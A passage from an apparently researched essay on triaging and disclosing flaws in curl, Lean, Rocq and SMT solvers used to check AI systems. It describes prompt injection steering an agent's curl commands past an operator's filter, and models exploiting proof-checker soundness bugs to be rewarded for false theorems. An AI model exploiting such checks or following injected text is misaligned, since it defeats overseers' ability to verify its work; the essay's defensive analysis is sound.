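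Nesbitt's comparison was informal, and he did not rerun the scanners on curl with the policy removed. Later evidence is less encouraging. On 5 November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which examines open-source projects that sign up for it, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three others were not bugs, and the patch proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix. The "just bugs" made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of ordinary reports earlier in the year. Part of the gap exists because the curl team had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, but Stenberg also thinks AI tools, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

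If a scanner does follow the policy, a company that scans curl or Lean before putting it to a new use will get results filtered by the maintainers' assumptions about the old use. The blogger who tested lean-zip removed its documentation to avoid a similar bias. An adopter could instead give the scanner a threat model for the new use and ask it to list every finding it demoted and why.

### The crafted command line

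Under curl's policy, a flaw is not a security issue if an attacker can use it only by tricking someone into running a specially crafted curl command. The reason given is that the attacker could just as well trick that person into running a command that wipes the machine. This reasoning is sound for a person typing at a terminal, because the terminal will run either command.

AI agents often work under tighter limits. Suppose an operator's filter lets an agent run only curl, a text-search tool and a proof checker. The agent reads web pages written by strangers, and instructions hidden in one of them influence the curl command it writes. The stranger then has some control over curl's options but cannot have the agent wipe the machine, because the filter would block that command. The curl maintainers' reasoning assumes that an attacker with this control could do something worse anyway, but here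 the stranger can't. If a flaw in how curl handles its options let the stranger run other code, the stranger could use curl to get around the filter.

A flaw in curl adds to the risk only if the operator restricts curl's options, or the files and addresses it can reach. Curl is designed to send files to a server and save downloads to disk, so an operator who approves it with whatever options the agent chooses has already given away much of what an attacker would want. Even with restrictions, if the operating system confines the agent and every program it starts, code that exploits curl is confined too. The crash that Nesbitt's scanner demoted would hardly matter in any of these settings, since crashing curl gives the agent no new powers. A memory error that an attacker could control would matter a great deal to an operator who relied on the filter alone.

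Apache Magpie is a set of instructions and tools for maintainers who use AI agents to handle security reports, code reviews and releases. Its threat model, published in November (Apache Magpie, 2026), treats any command an agent writes as untrusted when it reaches the checks outside the sandbox. It lists as one attacker a "steered agent", which has read hostile text and tries to follow its instructions. Magpie's developers would therefore have to take seriously a report that a crafted command had slipped past those checks, whereas curl's team would close a report about a crafted curl command. Both positions are reasonable, because Magpie's developers promise to control what agents run and curl's team has never promised that.

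### Review the premises, not every old bug

People adopting a tool can't re-examine every bug its maintainers have closed, but they can read the nineteen reasons for ruling bugs out in an afternoon. They can then check whether each reason still holds in the new setting and reopen only the bugs that were closed for a reason that no longer applies. curl publishes every report it has handled, valid or not, and since the autumn it has publicly labelled the ones it judged harmless "vuln:NONE".

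Such a review depends on how precisely the maintainers stated their reasons. Chromium's rule on null pointer bugs, a common type of error in which a program tries to use memory at or near address zero, is a good example. These crashes usually don't count as security bugs because every operating system that Chrome supports leaves at least the first 32 kilobytes of memory empty. The FAQ explains the basis for this on each operating system, so anyone who moves the code to another one knows which fact to check. Chromium's developers warn that a bug they consider harmless may become a security issue in a product built with a different compiler or library, and they hold whoever ships that product responsible for finding out. Rocq's label "unlikely to be activated by chance" is similarly useful because it states the condition that has changed. The entries with a blank risk line give an adopter nothing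 to review.

Changed circumstances can also justify less work. Chromium now treats certain out-of-range memory accesses as ordinary bugs because a hardened library turns them into safe crashes. But in August 2019 its developers expanded their threat model to include fingerprinting (recognising people by the technical quirks of their browsers), which they handle as a privacy problem rather than a vulnerability.

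Apache Magpie labels each claim in its threat model as coming from the project's documents, a maintainer's answer, an assumption or an inference from the code. Under the project's strict policy, nobody may close a report on the basis of an assumption or an inference. The developers also tested a draft on about 40 past issues, deciding how each one would be handled under the model without looking at the actual outcome. They then narrowed three claims so that nobody using the model would have dismissed an issue the project later fixed. The sample is small and a model can be fitted to old cases, but a proof assistant project could run the same test on its own bug list in a few days.

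Maintainers may most need to review the assumption that nobody would use the software in a certain way. Stenberg writes that many new reports come from AI models that try "crazy sequences or option combinations" that would almost never occur in real use. The curl team increasingly gives such reports no severity, since a CVE would make work for many people without protecting anyone. As with Rocq's risk labels, that reasoning suits software that people write and test. But a company that runs thousands of agents, each writing its own curl commands, can no longer dismiss a flaw just because the combination is strange.

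### The case against asking more of maintainers

Michael Sweet, who created the CUPS printing system, argues in *What is a Security Bug?* (2026) that libraries are not responsible for many of the problems blamed on them. When people tell him that a library bug causes a denial of service on their server, he replies that the library does not provide a service. Only the server's developer knows how much memory and processor time a request should get, so the server has to set the limits. Sweet does not count running out of memory on a large file as a vulnerability in the library. He also excludes failures that occur because a developer, rather than an attacker, passed a function something it does not allow, although the finished application may well be vulnerable. He blames an industry in which researchers need published CVEs or bounties to justify their time, while every security update creates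 an emergency for the people who have to install it.

He makes an exception for crashes caused by errors such as buffer overflows, because attackers can exploit those in unpredictable ways. Under his rule, maintainers are also responsible for soundness bugs. Lean's kernel is meant to check proofs, so if it accepts a false one, the kernel is at fault. Adopters are responsible for the rest: time and memory limits, isolation, and what happens when the checker crashes or never finishes. For example, a company is at fault if its pipeline treats a crashed checker as approval.

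A broader objection is that using a volunteer's code does not commit the volunteer to more than they promised. Stenberg points out that open-source projects typically give no guarantees, so the law does not oblige curl's team to fix anything. The team fixes problems to protect curl's reputation and because a few members sell support contracts that include secure releases, which companies can buy if they need a firmer commitment.

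Nick Wellnhofer took this position further than most. He was the volunteer maintainer of libxml2, a library for reading XML files, and spent several unpaid hours a week on security reports. In June 2025 he announced that he would stop honouring embargoes and treat security flaws like any other bug, to be fixed when he had time. He argued that libxml2 had never been good enough for browsers and operating systems, and that Apple, Google and Microsoft should not have built it into theirs. He stepped down later that year. The library had become critical because large companies adopted it, much as AI developers have adopted proof checkers, and he had never agreed to maintain it in that role. His policy protected his time but increased the risk to many people who had never chosen to use libxml2.

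FFmpeg, which much of the world's video software relies on, had a similar dispute that autumn. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had reported a flaw in FFmpeg's support for a video format used in a 1990s LucasArts game. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, but complained that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code and leaving the volunteers to fix them. They wanted Google to send patches or money. Google's defenders answered that the flaw was real whoever found it, and that users were safer knowing about it. They also had a point about the format, because although hardly anyone opens such a file by accident, an attacker can choose any format the program accepts. The developers' complaint about who does the repairs is still valid.

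### The volume of reports in 2026

Maintainers have had little time this year to reconsider old exclusions. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg's account from late May that security reports were reaching curl at four to five times the rate of 2024 and twice that of 2025, or more than one a day. Many took real work to judge. In one April week, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, he describes confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug. The release of 14 October still fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

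Stenberg writes that reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring, and that the current challenge is "high volume, high quality". Since 26 October the curl team has asked people to submit anything below high severity in public, so that more people can help. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below that line. The change gives attackers slightly longer to use minor flaws before a fix reaches users, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. He also considered dismissing low-severity vulnerabilities altogether, but decided against it because someone else in the CVE programme would then issue the records, which limits a maintainer's power to rule bugs out.

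The Node.js team received 352 reports in the two years to March 2026, an average of about 15 a month, but 65 of them came in March alone. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js and related projects, also says that maintainers of Express and Lodash, two other widely used JavaScript packages, reject 70 to 90% of the reports they receive. The foundation published three CVEs in the second half of 2025 and 49 in the first half of 2026. The Node.js team now uses a language model to compare reports with the project's threat model and earlier CVEs when preparing a security release. The threat model's written trust boundaries therefore save work both before and after someone sends a report, although the tool was still in beta in June.

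Risky Business' *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* reported in July that the Linux kernel project had published 442 CVEs in three days. Most were minor, and AI tools had probably found them, though this was unconfirmed. Two months earlier, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were reporting the same bugs. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes his advice that anyone who finds a bug with AI should read the documentation and write a patch, because someone else has probably found the bug too. The duplicate reports are also a security concern, because an attacker with the same tools would presumably find the same bugs.

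Some projects have responded by asking more of reporters. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of a flaw and its consequences. Django asks reporters to leave out severity scores and long background sections. It also tells any AI tool that helps write a report to end with a paragraph giving the meaning of life according to Monty Python and the tool's view on whether P = NP. If that paragraph is still in the report Django receives, probably nobody read the report before sending it.

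### What AI companies have contributed

According to Risky Business, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised money to help open-source projects deal with the reports their models generate. The article gives no amounts. The help that curl's maintainers describe has been mostly labour and computing. In early June, an engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week of studying curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg writes in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that this produced a list of 22 issues, one of which the team had by then confirmed as a vulnerability. Eighteen vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release.

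Anthropic's scanning is harder to judge. Luna Tong, who works there, used OSS Scanner to find the most serious flaw fixed in curl's October release, one of the project's worst in a long time. Finding it before an attacker did was clearly worthwhile. The November batch came with demonstrations and often suggested patches, but Stenberg says most of the fixes still took human effort. Of the 45 findings, 41 identified real problems, and 11 of those were still unfixed when he wrote. He called the findings trivial and said the team might reconsider taking part if later batches were similar. Free scanning saves a project the work of looking for bugs, but that work wasn't what was overwhelming curl.

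Paying someone to do the triage comes closer to giving maintainers what they lack. Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security work, is paying for Ulises Gascón to work as a security engineer at the OpenJS Foundation from June to December 2026. Gascón is the first point of contact for new disclosures, helps projects through serious incidents and is writing consistent criteria for recurring kinds of report. A proof assistant project would need much the same work to turn a bug list written for honest users into a policy for untrusted proofs. Because the grant lasts only seven months, the foundation is automating as much of the job as it can before volunteers have to take it over again.

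## How flaws in checking tools are disclosed and recorded

After maintainers assess and fix a flaw, they still have to tell the tool's users, many of whom they do not know. Most organisations learn about flaws from CVE records and the services that copy them. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report and released the fix the same day, but the CVE record came out 23 days later.

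### A public report and a faulty advisory

The Collatz bug was never secret. Kumar published his false disproof three days before the developers knew which flaw it used, and Gopinathan reported the flaw on Lean's public issue tracker. Brossard then published his advisory, a second working demonstration and a request for a CVE on 2 August. He quoted de Moura's reaction to the bug, "This is going to keep happening," and noted that Lean had no security policy file and had not turned on GitHub's private reporting, so a finder had no obvious way to report such a flaw privately.

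More than three years earlier, in Böving's thread, Wieser had favoured turning on apparently the same reporting feature. De Moura lists the work that followed the Collatz bug, including regression tests, a stricter kernel and support for people who write new kernels, but he mentions no change to how people report flaws. He may have seen no need for one, since a public report had led to a fix in an hour.

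Policy files also give AI systems better context and improve their findings, according to remarks by Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA at a forum on AI in July, recorded in notes from the CVE Program (2026). Lean's manual already has a threat model, so a policy file for Lean could be little more than a link to that model and a private address.

Brossard's advisory contained mistakes that mattered to users. He wrote that no stable release had the fix, but the Lean Language Reference dates version 4.32.2 to 28 July, and de Moura wrote on 1 August that the patch releases were out. Brossard's list of affected versions could have done more harm, because it ended at 4.31.0. Version 4.32.1, dated 22 July in the Lean Language Reference, also had the Collatz bug, so someone running it could have concluded from the advisory that they were safe.

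He also reported that nanoda had accepted the disproof, but did not mention that a newer version would reject it. Anyone who relied on the advisory alone would have missed the developers' advice to update both programs.

### Who may issue a CVE

VulnCheck, rather than Lean's developers, wrote the CVE record. The company sells information about vulnerabilities and acted as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved the number on 10 August and published the record on 20 August.

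The CVE Program gives every CNA a scope. Microsoft covers its own products, for example, and curl's team covers curl. VulnCheck's scope is much wider and includes flaws that it finds or that others report to it, in any product no other CNA covers. Under the program's 2024 rules, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the project has no CNA of its own, a company like VulnCheck can assign one without the maintainers' consent.

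The rules define a vulnerability broadly enough to include soundness bugs. The definition covers conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Even without a written policy, a proof checker has an obvious implicit one, which is to reject false proofs.

A project that disagrees with a record first contacts the CNA that published it. If they can't agree, the project can appeal to the organisation that supervises the CNA, and then to one of the program's top-level organisations. The CNA may correct the record, withdraw it, or leave it in place marked as disputed. A message to VulnCheck should be enough to correct a version number, without a formal dispute.

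Maintainers who want to write their own records can instead draft an advisory on GitHub and ask GitHub, itself a CNA, for an identifier, or they can apply to become a CNA. Either option would let Lean's developers say in the record whether a bug affects comparator users, but would mean more administrative work for a small team. At the July forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, said that CVE procedures designed for organisations with security staff may be difficult for volunteer maintainers.

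Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that the CNAs of last resort, which handle cases no other CNA covers, may have to decide on incomplete technical information. They depend on suppliers to confirm findings, and overloaded suppliers may not answer in time. AI tools make this worse by finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components with no clear owner. Participants reached no clear consensus on how far to change the program.

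### Checking the records

Von Hippel and Thomas, who made the bet on Lean's next false proof, want soundness bugs to get CVEs. They also want proof assistant projects to have enough resources to fix such bugs instead of dismissing them as uninteresting. VulnCheck has begun assigning CVEs to soundness bugs, with mixed results.

VulnCheck's record of the Collatz bug improved on Brossard's advisory. It correctly listed every version before 4.32.2 as affected, along with an early test version of 4.33.0. It also separated the flaw from a technique that the demonstration used to reach it. Brossard had presented that technique as part of the cause.

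Records published four days later were less reliable. The table compares VulnCheck's records of three fixes with reports from the developers or from Fedora, a Linux distribution.

| Flaw | Fix reported by Lean or Fedora | CVE record published | Fix in the CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz bug in Lean | 4.32.2, on 28 July | 20 August | 4.32.2 |
| Hulin's bug in Lean | 4.32.1, on 22 July | 24 August | 4.32.2 |
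| Rocq bug that can leave a safety check off | 9.3.0, in Fedora from 6 October | 24 August | None |

For Hulin's bug, the record links to the same issue and the same code change as the notes for 4.32.1, so a second fix does not explain the difference. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, repeats the error and lists 4.32.1 as affected. Software generated the entry's list of versions from a loosely written range, and the list includes Lean 3.0.0 and tags for conference papers from as early as 2015, but not Lean 4.31.0. A scanner that relied on that list would miss the version in which Brossard demonstrated a flaw of the same kind.

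On 26 October, messages about Hulin's bug and the Rocq bug appeared on the mailing list that had carried Brossard's advisory, and the CVE records now link to them. According to HOL, a security vendor, the record for Hulin's bug was updated that day, but it still listed 4.32.2 as the fixed version when HOL checked on 23 November.

In the third case, Rocq could leave a safety check off after reporting that it was on again. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* ends with "No fix is available," which was probably true in August. As of 21 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) still advised users to limit their use of the affected feature until a fix came out, although Fedora had shipped 9.3.0 as the fix more than six weeks earlier.

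This advice is reasonable for someone writing their own proofs, but it doesn't protect a company that accepts proofs from an AI, because the AI chooses which features to use. The company would have to reject any proof that uses the feature.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) gives worse advice about Hulin's bug. Its AI-written recommendation is to upgrade Lean, after which "no other mitigations are necessary". Upgrading would be enough for most software, but proofs that an old version of a proof checker accepted may still be invalid, so anyone who took proofs from an untrusted source has to check them again with the new version. Brossard's advisory included this step, but VulnCheck left it out of its descriptions of both Lean bugs.

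VulnCheck also left out comparator, so a company that runs comparator could not tell from the records which update could wait. VulnCheck did mention coqchk in its record of the Rocq command that fails to list every assumption.

The categories in CVE records also fit these flaws poorly. They come from a standard list of software weaknesses, whose labels describe the programming mistake rather than the result. VulnCheck filed Hulin's bug under improper input validation, the Rocq safety-check bug under incomplete cleanup and the missing assumptions under insufficient logging. All three let someone pass off a false theorem as proved, but a search by category would not find them together.

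### One description, copied many times

These errors spread because few people add to a record after its CNA has written it. OffSeq labels the evidence as thin for both bugs it describes, since only VulnCheck had scored them. NIST, which runs the US database NVD, used to analyse nearly every record, but in 2026 it began to concentrate on flaws that attackers already use and on software that matters most to the US government. A soundness bug in Rocq is unlikely to fall into either category.

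Vulnerability records are at least copied quickly. VulnCheck published the records for Hulin's Lean bug and the Rocq safety-check bug within the same second, at 20:08 UTC on 24 August, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) and its entry for the Lean bug. Thirteen minutes later, an automatic import created Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), which has "Critical" in its title but "medium" in its severity field. At 20:52, Vasilev (2026) opened a bug report, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, for Rocq's Fedora packagers.

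Fedora's users then waited six weeks for the update, which reached Fedora 45 on 6 October and Fedora 44 a day later. For Fedora 45, Rocq came in a batch of 209 packages, apparently a general rebuild of software written in the programming language OCaml. The CVE record got the flaw onto a packager's list within an hour, but there is little sign that it sped up the update. The updates also closed the bug that Vasilev (2026) had opened for another Rocq flaw, which Rocq's developers had already fixed in 9.2.0.

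Distribution packages matter even less for Lean. Lean projects usually specify the exact version they need, and a separate tool downloads it, so one computer may have several versions that the operating system's updater does not update. A company that uses Lean to check proofs has to find and replace those copies itself.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE to the July forum as a naming system, and Ray Carney of the security company Tenable added that an organisation cannot tell from a record what to fix first. The Lean and Rocq records work as names for the flaws, but they appeared late for anyone relying on them as warnings. An adopter who waited for the Collatz bug's CVE would have learned of the bug 26 days after a working exploit became public. People who use a checker to judge AI need to follow its release notes directly.

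### Public reports or embargoes

The usual argument for embargoing a flaw in ordinary software is that attackers should not learn about it before users can install a fix. Google's Project Zero made 90 days a common limit. Anthropic's policy for flaws found by Claude also uses 90 days by default, and the company usually waits about 45 days after a fix before giving full technical details. OpenAI's June 2025 policy favours private reports and sets no fixed deadline.

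Ninety days is a long time to keep a flaw in a proof checker private, because a training run can submit millions of proofs in that time. If Lean's developers can repair most kernel flaws nearly as quickly as they repaired the Collatz bug, a report needs to stay private for only a day or two.

A flaw is also hard to keep secret once the repair begins. Lean's developers work in public, and a capable model can infer the flaw from the code change that fixes it. The developers could prepare the change privately and publish it with a release, but they could not sensibly hide it for another 45 days.

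Other people may find the flaw in the meantime. Participants in the July forum reported many duplicate findings, and Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a flaw and receive an outside report of it months later. If two companies' models can find the same kernel bug in the same week, an embargo mostly hides it from users who haven't looked for it.

Those users have an unusual reason to want details early, since a description of the bug helps them decide which old proofs to recheck first. Evidence of an attack on a web server may disappear, but a false proof usually remains in a file, and a repaired kernel will reject it. Once the fix is out, a company needs only the new kernel to recheck everything it accepted from untrusted authors and learn whether anyone exploited the bug.

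Public tests also help people who write other checkers. The Lean project added tests for the Collatz exploit to Kernel Arena, a public site where developers compare kernels. Anyone who writes a Lean checker can run these tests to see whether it has the same mistake that lean4lean had. A private warning would have to reach everyone who has written a checker, and Lean's developers may not know all of these people.

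The best argument for more secrecy is that the attacker may be an AI system that can read public bug reports. Kumar's model may have seen the report of nanoda's bug, and any agent with web access can search an issue tracker while it works on a proof.

How much a public report helps a model exploit a flaw depends on when the model can read it. A model that trains without a network connection cannot look up a newly filed report. A later model may learn about the report from its training data, but by then the flaw should be fixed in any checker whose owner keeps it up to date. The danger is therefore greatest for flaws that stay unfixed for a long time.

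Rocq's public list includes such flaws and is probably in models' training data, because it is in a popular repository. VulnCheck used the list for its record of the incomplete assumptions command, so that CVE gave attackers no new information. It copied the information from a file that Rocq's developers read into databases that security staff read. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72704*, VulnCheck also published a record for another Rocq bug while the fix was still waiting for approval.

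Removing the unfixed entries from the list now would hurt users and would not affect models already trained on them. Adopters can use the list to block the features involved or to add coqchk where it catches the problem. For Rocq's traditional users, who write their own proofs, the list is documentation of known flaws, but an adopter has to treat it as a list of attacks that its model may already have learned.

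A short private period followed by full publication seems the best compromise for new flaws. The finder would report the flaw privately, and the tool's developers would prepare a release and warn the developers of other checkers. Everyone else would then get the fix, a list of affected versions and a test at the same time. If a repair will take weeks, the tool's developers should at least tell adopters early which feature to block. None of this was possible for the Collatz bug, because Kumar published the exploit first. Whoever judges a model's proofs can reduce the remaining risk by cutting off the model's web access while it writes them.

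### What European law requires

Proof assistant users have worried about disclosure law since at least September 2023, when *Lean and the upcoming Cyber Resilience Act* (Srinivas and Konstantoulas, 2023) discussed a draft EU law on the security of software and connected devices. Konstantoulas feared that the law would trap open-source projects. Srinivas doubted that Lean could count as purely academic, since at least two of its creators worked for companies, and he could not tell which standards would apply to a proof assistant.

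The final Act, adopted in 2024, partly resolves this. An open-source project does not become a commercial product just because companies contribute to it or fund it. The Act places most duties on manufacturers, who put products on the EU market under their own name, and lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The Lean FRO looks like a plausible steward because many companies build on Lean, though a lawyer might disagree.

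Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take care when choosing components, including open-source ones. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainers and share any fix they have written. For a company that sells a product containing Lean's kernel, reporting kernel flaws and sharing fixes would become legally required rather than voluntary.

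Stewards will need a documented security policy that encourages people to report vulnerabilities, which is close to what Brossard found missing from Lean. They must also cooperate with regulators, and they face no fines under the Act. The article that gives stewards a limited duty to report exploited flaws applies only from December 2027, so they do not appear to have that duty yet.

The reporting rule has a gap for AI training. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A model that learns to exploit Lean on its developer's own computers hardly fits that definition. The developer's training system is also not a product on the EU market unless the developer sells it.

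### When a model finds a flaw by cheating

Von Hippel asked whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs on purpose, and the question has only a partial answer. De Moura describes a deliberate search by Selsam just after the Collatz bug, but that account does not cover the three flaws Selsam reported in September.

How a model found a bug in Lean makes little difference to Lean's developers, because the repair is the same. It matters to other people who train models with Lean. If ordinary training led a model to the bug, their own models may find it too, and they should search their records. That search is less urgent if an expert had to direct a specialised model at the kernel for weeks. How the bug was found also affects how far anyone should trust proofs from the model that found it.

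OpenAI's disclosure policy covers flaws the company comes across while using other people's software, so it should cover a Lean bug discovered in training. But a disclosure policy mainly deals with which software has the flaw, how to reproduce it and when to publish. A company could follow the policy without ever mentioning that it had rewarded a model for using the flaw.

AI law would seldom require developers to disclose flaws in checking tools. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Such a case must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that earns rewards for false theorems in an experiment would rarely meet that standard, even if the same behavior could matter later.

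When a model cheats in training by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel, the bug matters outside the lab because other companies and mathematicians depend on the same code. Most cheating involves the lab's own tests, which nobody else uses, and it happens so often that a lab could reasonably object that reporting every case would produce too many trivial reports. A lab also has a motive to stay quiet about a kernel bug, since a report may reveal how it trains its models or cast doubt on a result it has announced.

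The lab should therefore send two reports. One should tell the maintainers what the flaw is, which versions it affects, and whether it works against comparator or the independent checkers. The lab should send this one at once, without waiting to finish investigating its model's behaviour.

The second report can come later and should be public. It should state whether training rewarded the exploit, roughly how often and for how long, and whether the model could have read about the flaw beforehand. It should also identify any released model that came from the affected training and any published proofs the lab has rechecked as a result. If the lab cannot tell whether the model found the bug by itself or followed a researcher's hint, the lab should say so. Lean users had to work out for themselves what had happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and could do so only because DeepSeek had published the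 model's proofs.

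## What solver and sandbox projects promise

A proof assistant produces a proof that can be rechecked, but a solver may return only a one-word answer. A program that escapes from a sandbox can delete the record of what it did. Companies already use solvers and sandboxes to control AI systems, and the developers of these tools have their own ways of deciding which flaws matter.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a certificate

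When a solver answers "satisfiable", it gives an example to try, as with the shop's voucher. An answer of "unsatisfiable" covers every possible combination of values, so no single example can support it. Some solvers can instead write a certificate, which is a list of small steps that ends in a contradiction, with a fixed rule to justify each step. A separate and much simpler program can check the steps without repeating the search.

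AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, has an example about parental leave. Under a company's rule, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible. A chatbot tells a full-time employee with 18 months' service that she is eligible. To test the answer, a program can suppose that the chatbot is wrong and ask the solver whether these statements could all be true:

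- If an employee is full-time and has served more than 12 months, she is eligible.
- This employee is full-time and has served 18 months.
- She is not eligible.

The certificate is short. Because 18 is more than 12, the rule applies and she is eligible, which contradicts the last statement. In general, a claim C follows from rules R and facts P exactly when R ∧ P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A solver can check an AI agent's proposed action the same way, by searching for a case where the action would break a rule.

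If the solver wrongly answers "satisfiable", the check blocks a harmless action, and anyone who tries the solver's example will find that it doesn't work. If it wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", a forbidden action goes ahead, and nobody has much reason to look for a mistake in a check that passed.

Until February 2026, cvc5 had a bug of this dangerous kind. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains how the company found it while testing a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. The part of cvc5 that handles the arithmetic in these programs reported that a formula had no solution when it had several. At least two public verifiers used that part, and either could in principle have passed a faulty program as safe. An original developer of that part confirmed the bug and approved the fix, which moved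 six lines of code.

### What fuzzing found in Z3 and cvc5

Crashes are easy for a fuzzer to detect, but detecting wrong answers requires something to check them against. Researchers have solved this in two ways. One is to build each formula around a known solution, so that a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" must be wrong. The other is to give the same formula to several solvers and look for disagreements.

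STORM, the fuzzer in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), tests solvers on formulas with known solutions, which it makes by altering existing formulas. It found 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers. The solvers' developers confirmed all 29 and had fixed 19 by the time of the paper. None of the original formulas had exposed any of these bugs, so a solver could pass its usual tests and still have them.

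*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a much larger campaign, which ran from September 2019 to September 2020. Its tool, OpFuzz, swaps one operator in a formula for another that accepts the same kinds of value, such as "less than" for "at least". The campaign produced 1,092 bug reports for Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The developers confirmed 819 bugs as real and distinct, including 184 soundness bugs, 27 of them in CVC4. About 60% of the confirmed bugs appeared in the solvers' default modes, so they could affect users who had never changed a setting.

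Later work used language models. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) reports that when earlier researchers had models write test formulas directly, about half were invalid. Sun and colleagues instead had a model read the solvers' documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. A solver such as Z3 or cvc5 tried 20 sample pieces from each program, and the model corrected the program for up to ten rounds. The fuzzer then put new pieces into the frames of old formulas and compared the solvers' answers. This produced 45 bug reports on Z3 and cvc5. Developers confirmed 43 of the bugs and fixed 40.

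Sun and colleagues say that general fuzzers tend to miss bugs in new and solver-specific features. They also describe a cvc5 bug that appeared only when the formula contained an element that barely affected its meaning. An engineer would be unlikely to write such a formula, but a system that generates millions of formulas might produce one.

These counts show that solvers have had far more known soundness bugs than proof assistants. That is unsurprising, because a solver is a large program built for speed, with no small kernel to check its conclusions unless the user asks for a certificate and checks it. The counts don't measure the chance of a wrong answer in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for unusual formulas and developers fixed most of the bugs they found.

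The OpFuzz team sent about three reports a day for a year, and developers had to choose among them. In *Responsible and Effective Bugfinding*, the computer scientist John Regehr explains that handling a bug report usually takes far more effort than finding the bug. Developers often believe that no human user will run into a fuzzer's odd cases, and Regehr thinks they are sometimes right. He suggests that a bug may not matter much if it needs an obscure combination of options. Rocq's developers reasoned similarly when they rated bugs by the chance of an accident.

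Regehr praised the CVC4 developers for publishing guidelines on which bugs they did and did not want reported. The guidelines were written for people using fuzzers and were an early counterpart to curl's list of exclusions. The cvc5 team has since turned its guidelines into a setting.

### A mode for the well-tested features

Version 1.3.0 of cvc5 introduced the current form of its "safe mode". According to cvc5's *NEWS.md*, this mode allows the same features that the developers' fuzzing guidelines cover. Turning it on therefore restricts users to the part of cvc5 where the developers want people to look for bugs. Adopters have to read and apply the reasons in Rocq's risk labels and curl's exclusions themselves, whereas cvc5 can enforce its developers' restrictions automatically.

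cvc5's *Options* lists three settings:

| Setting | Restrictions | Proofs and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (the default) | None | May be incomplete |
| Stable | No expert options or theories, and at most one regular option | May be incomplete |
| Safe | The same as stable | Only features with full support for both |

A theory here is a subject the solver can reason about, such as whole numbers or text strings. The developers expect certificates to be complete for everything that safe mode allows, and a separate program called Ethos can check them. Outside safe mode, a certificate may contain steps that the reader must take on trust. Versions of cvc5 built for safe mode treat an incomplete certificate as a failure.

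By default, though, cvc5 doesn't write or check certificates, and it doesn't check the examples it gives for "satisfiable" answers. These defaults suit an engineer who runs thousands of queries and wants quick answers. A company that installs cvc5 to judge an AI system and keeps the defaults will run it without these checks.

TBTL could not have used cvc5's safe mode to avoid the bug it found. The bug was in finite-field arithmetic, which safe mode excludes, and TBTL's verifier exists to reason about finite fields. Safe mode is also unusable for anyone who relies on cvc5's finite-field solvers to verify zero-knowledge programs, where a single mistake can put a great deal of money at risk. These users depend on a feature that cvc5's developers still classify as being for experts.

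A certificate doesn't make a solver correct. Paxian and Biere (2026) fuzzed 43 solvers for a related problem, satisfying as many constraints as possible when not all of them can hold. In 100 hours they found new failures in almost all of the solvers. They also found failures in three that produce certificates, including a critical soundness error in one certified solver. The protection comes from checking every certificate with another program and rejecting the answer if the check fails.

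The cvc5 team gives soundness bugs much less prominence than Lean's developers do. The notes for cvc5 version 1.2.1 list a soundness fix in one line, between a renamed option and a change to how cvc5 prints declarations, with no severity rating or list of affected versions. Lean's developers dedicated one release to Hulin's bug and another to the Collatz bug.

### Using a solver to check an AI's answers

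AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a language model's answers against a company's written rules. Language models first translate the user's question and the model's answer into logic. A solver then tests the translation against the rules, which AWS writes in a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers.

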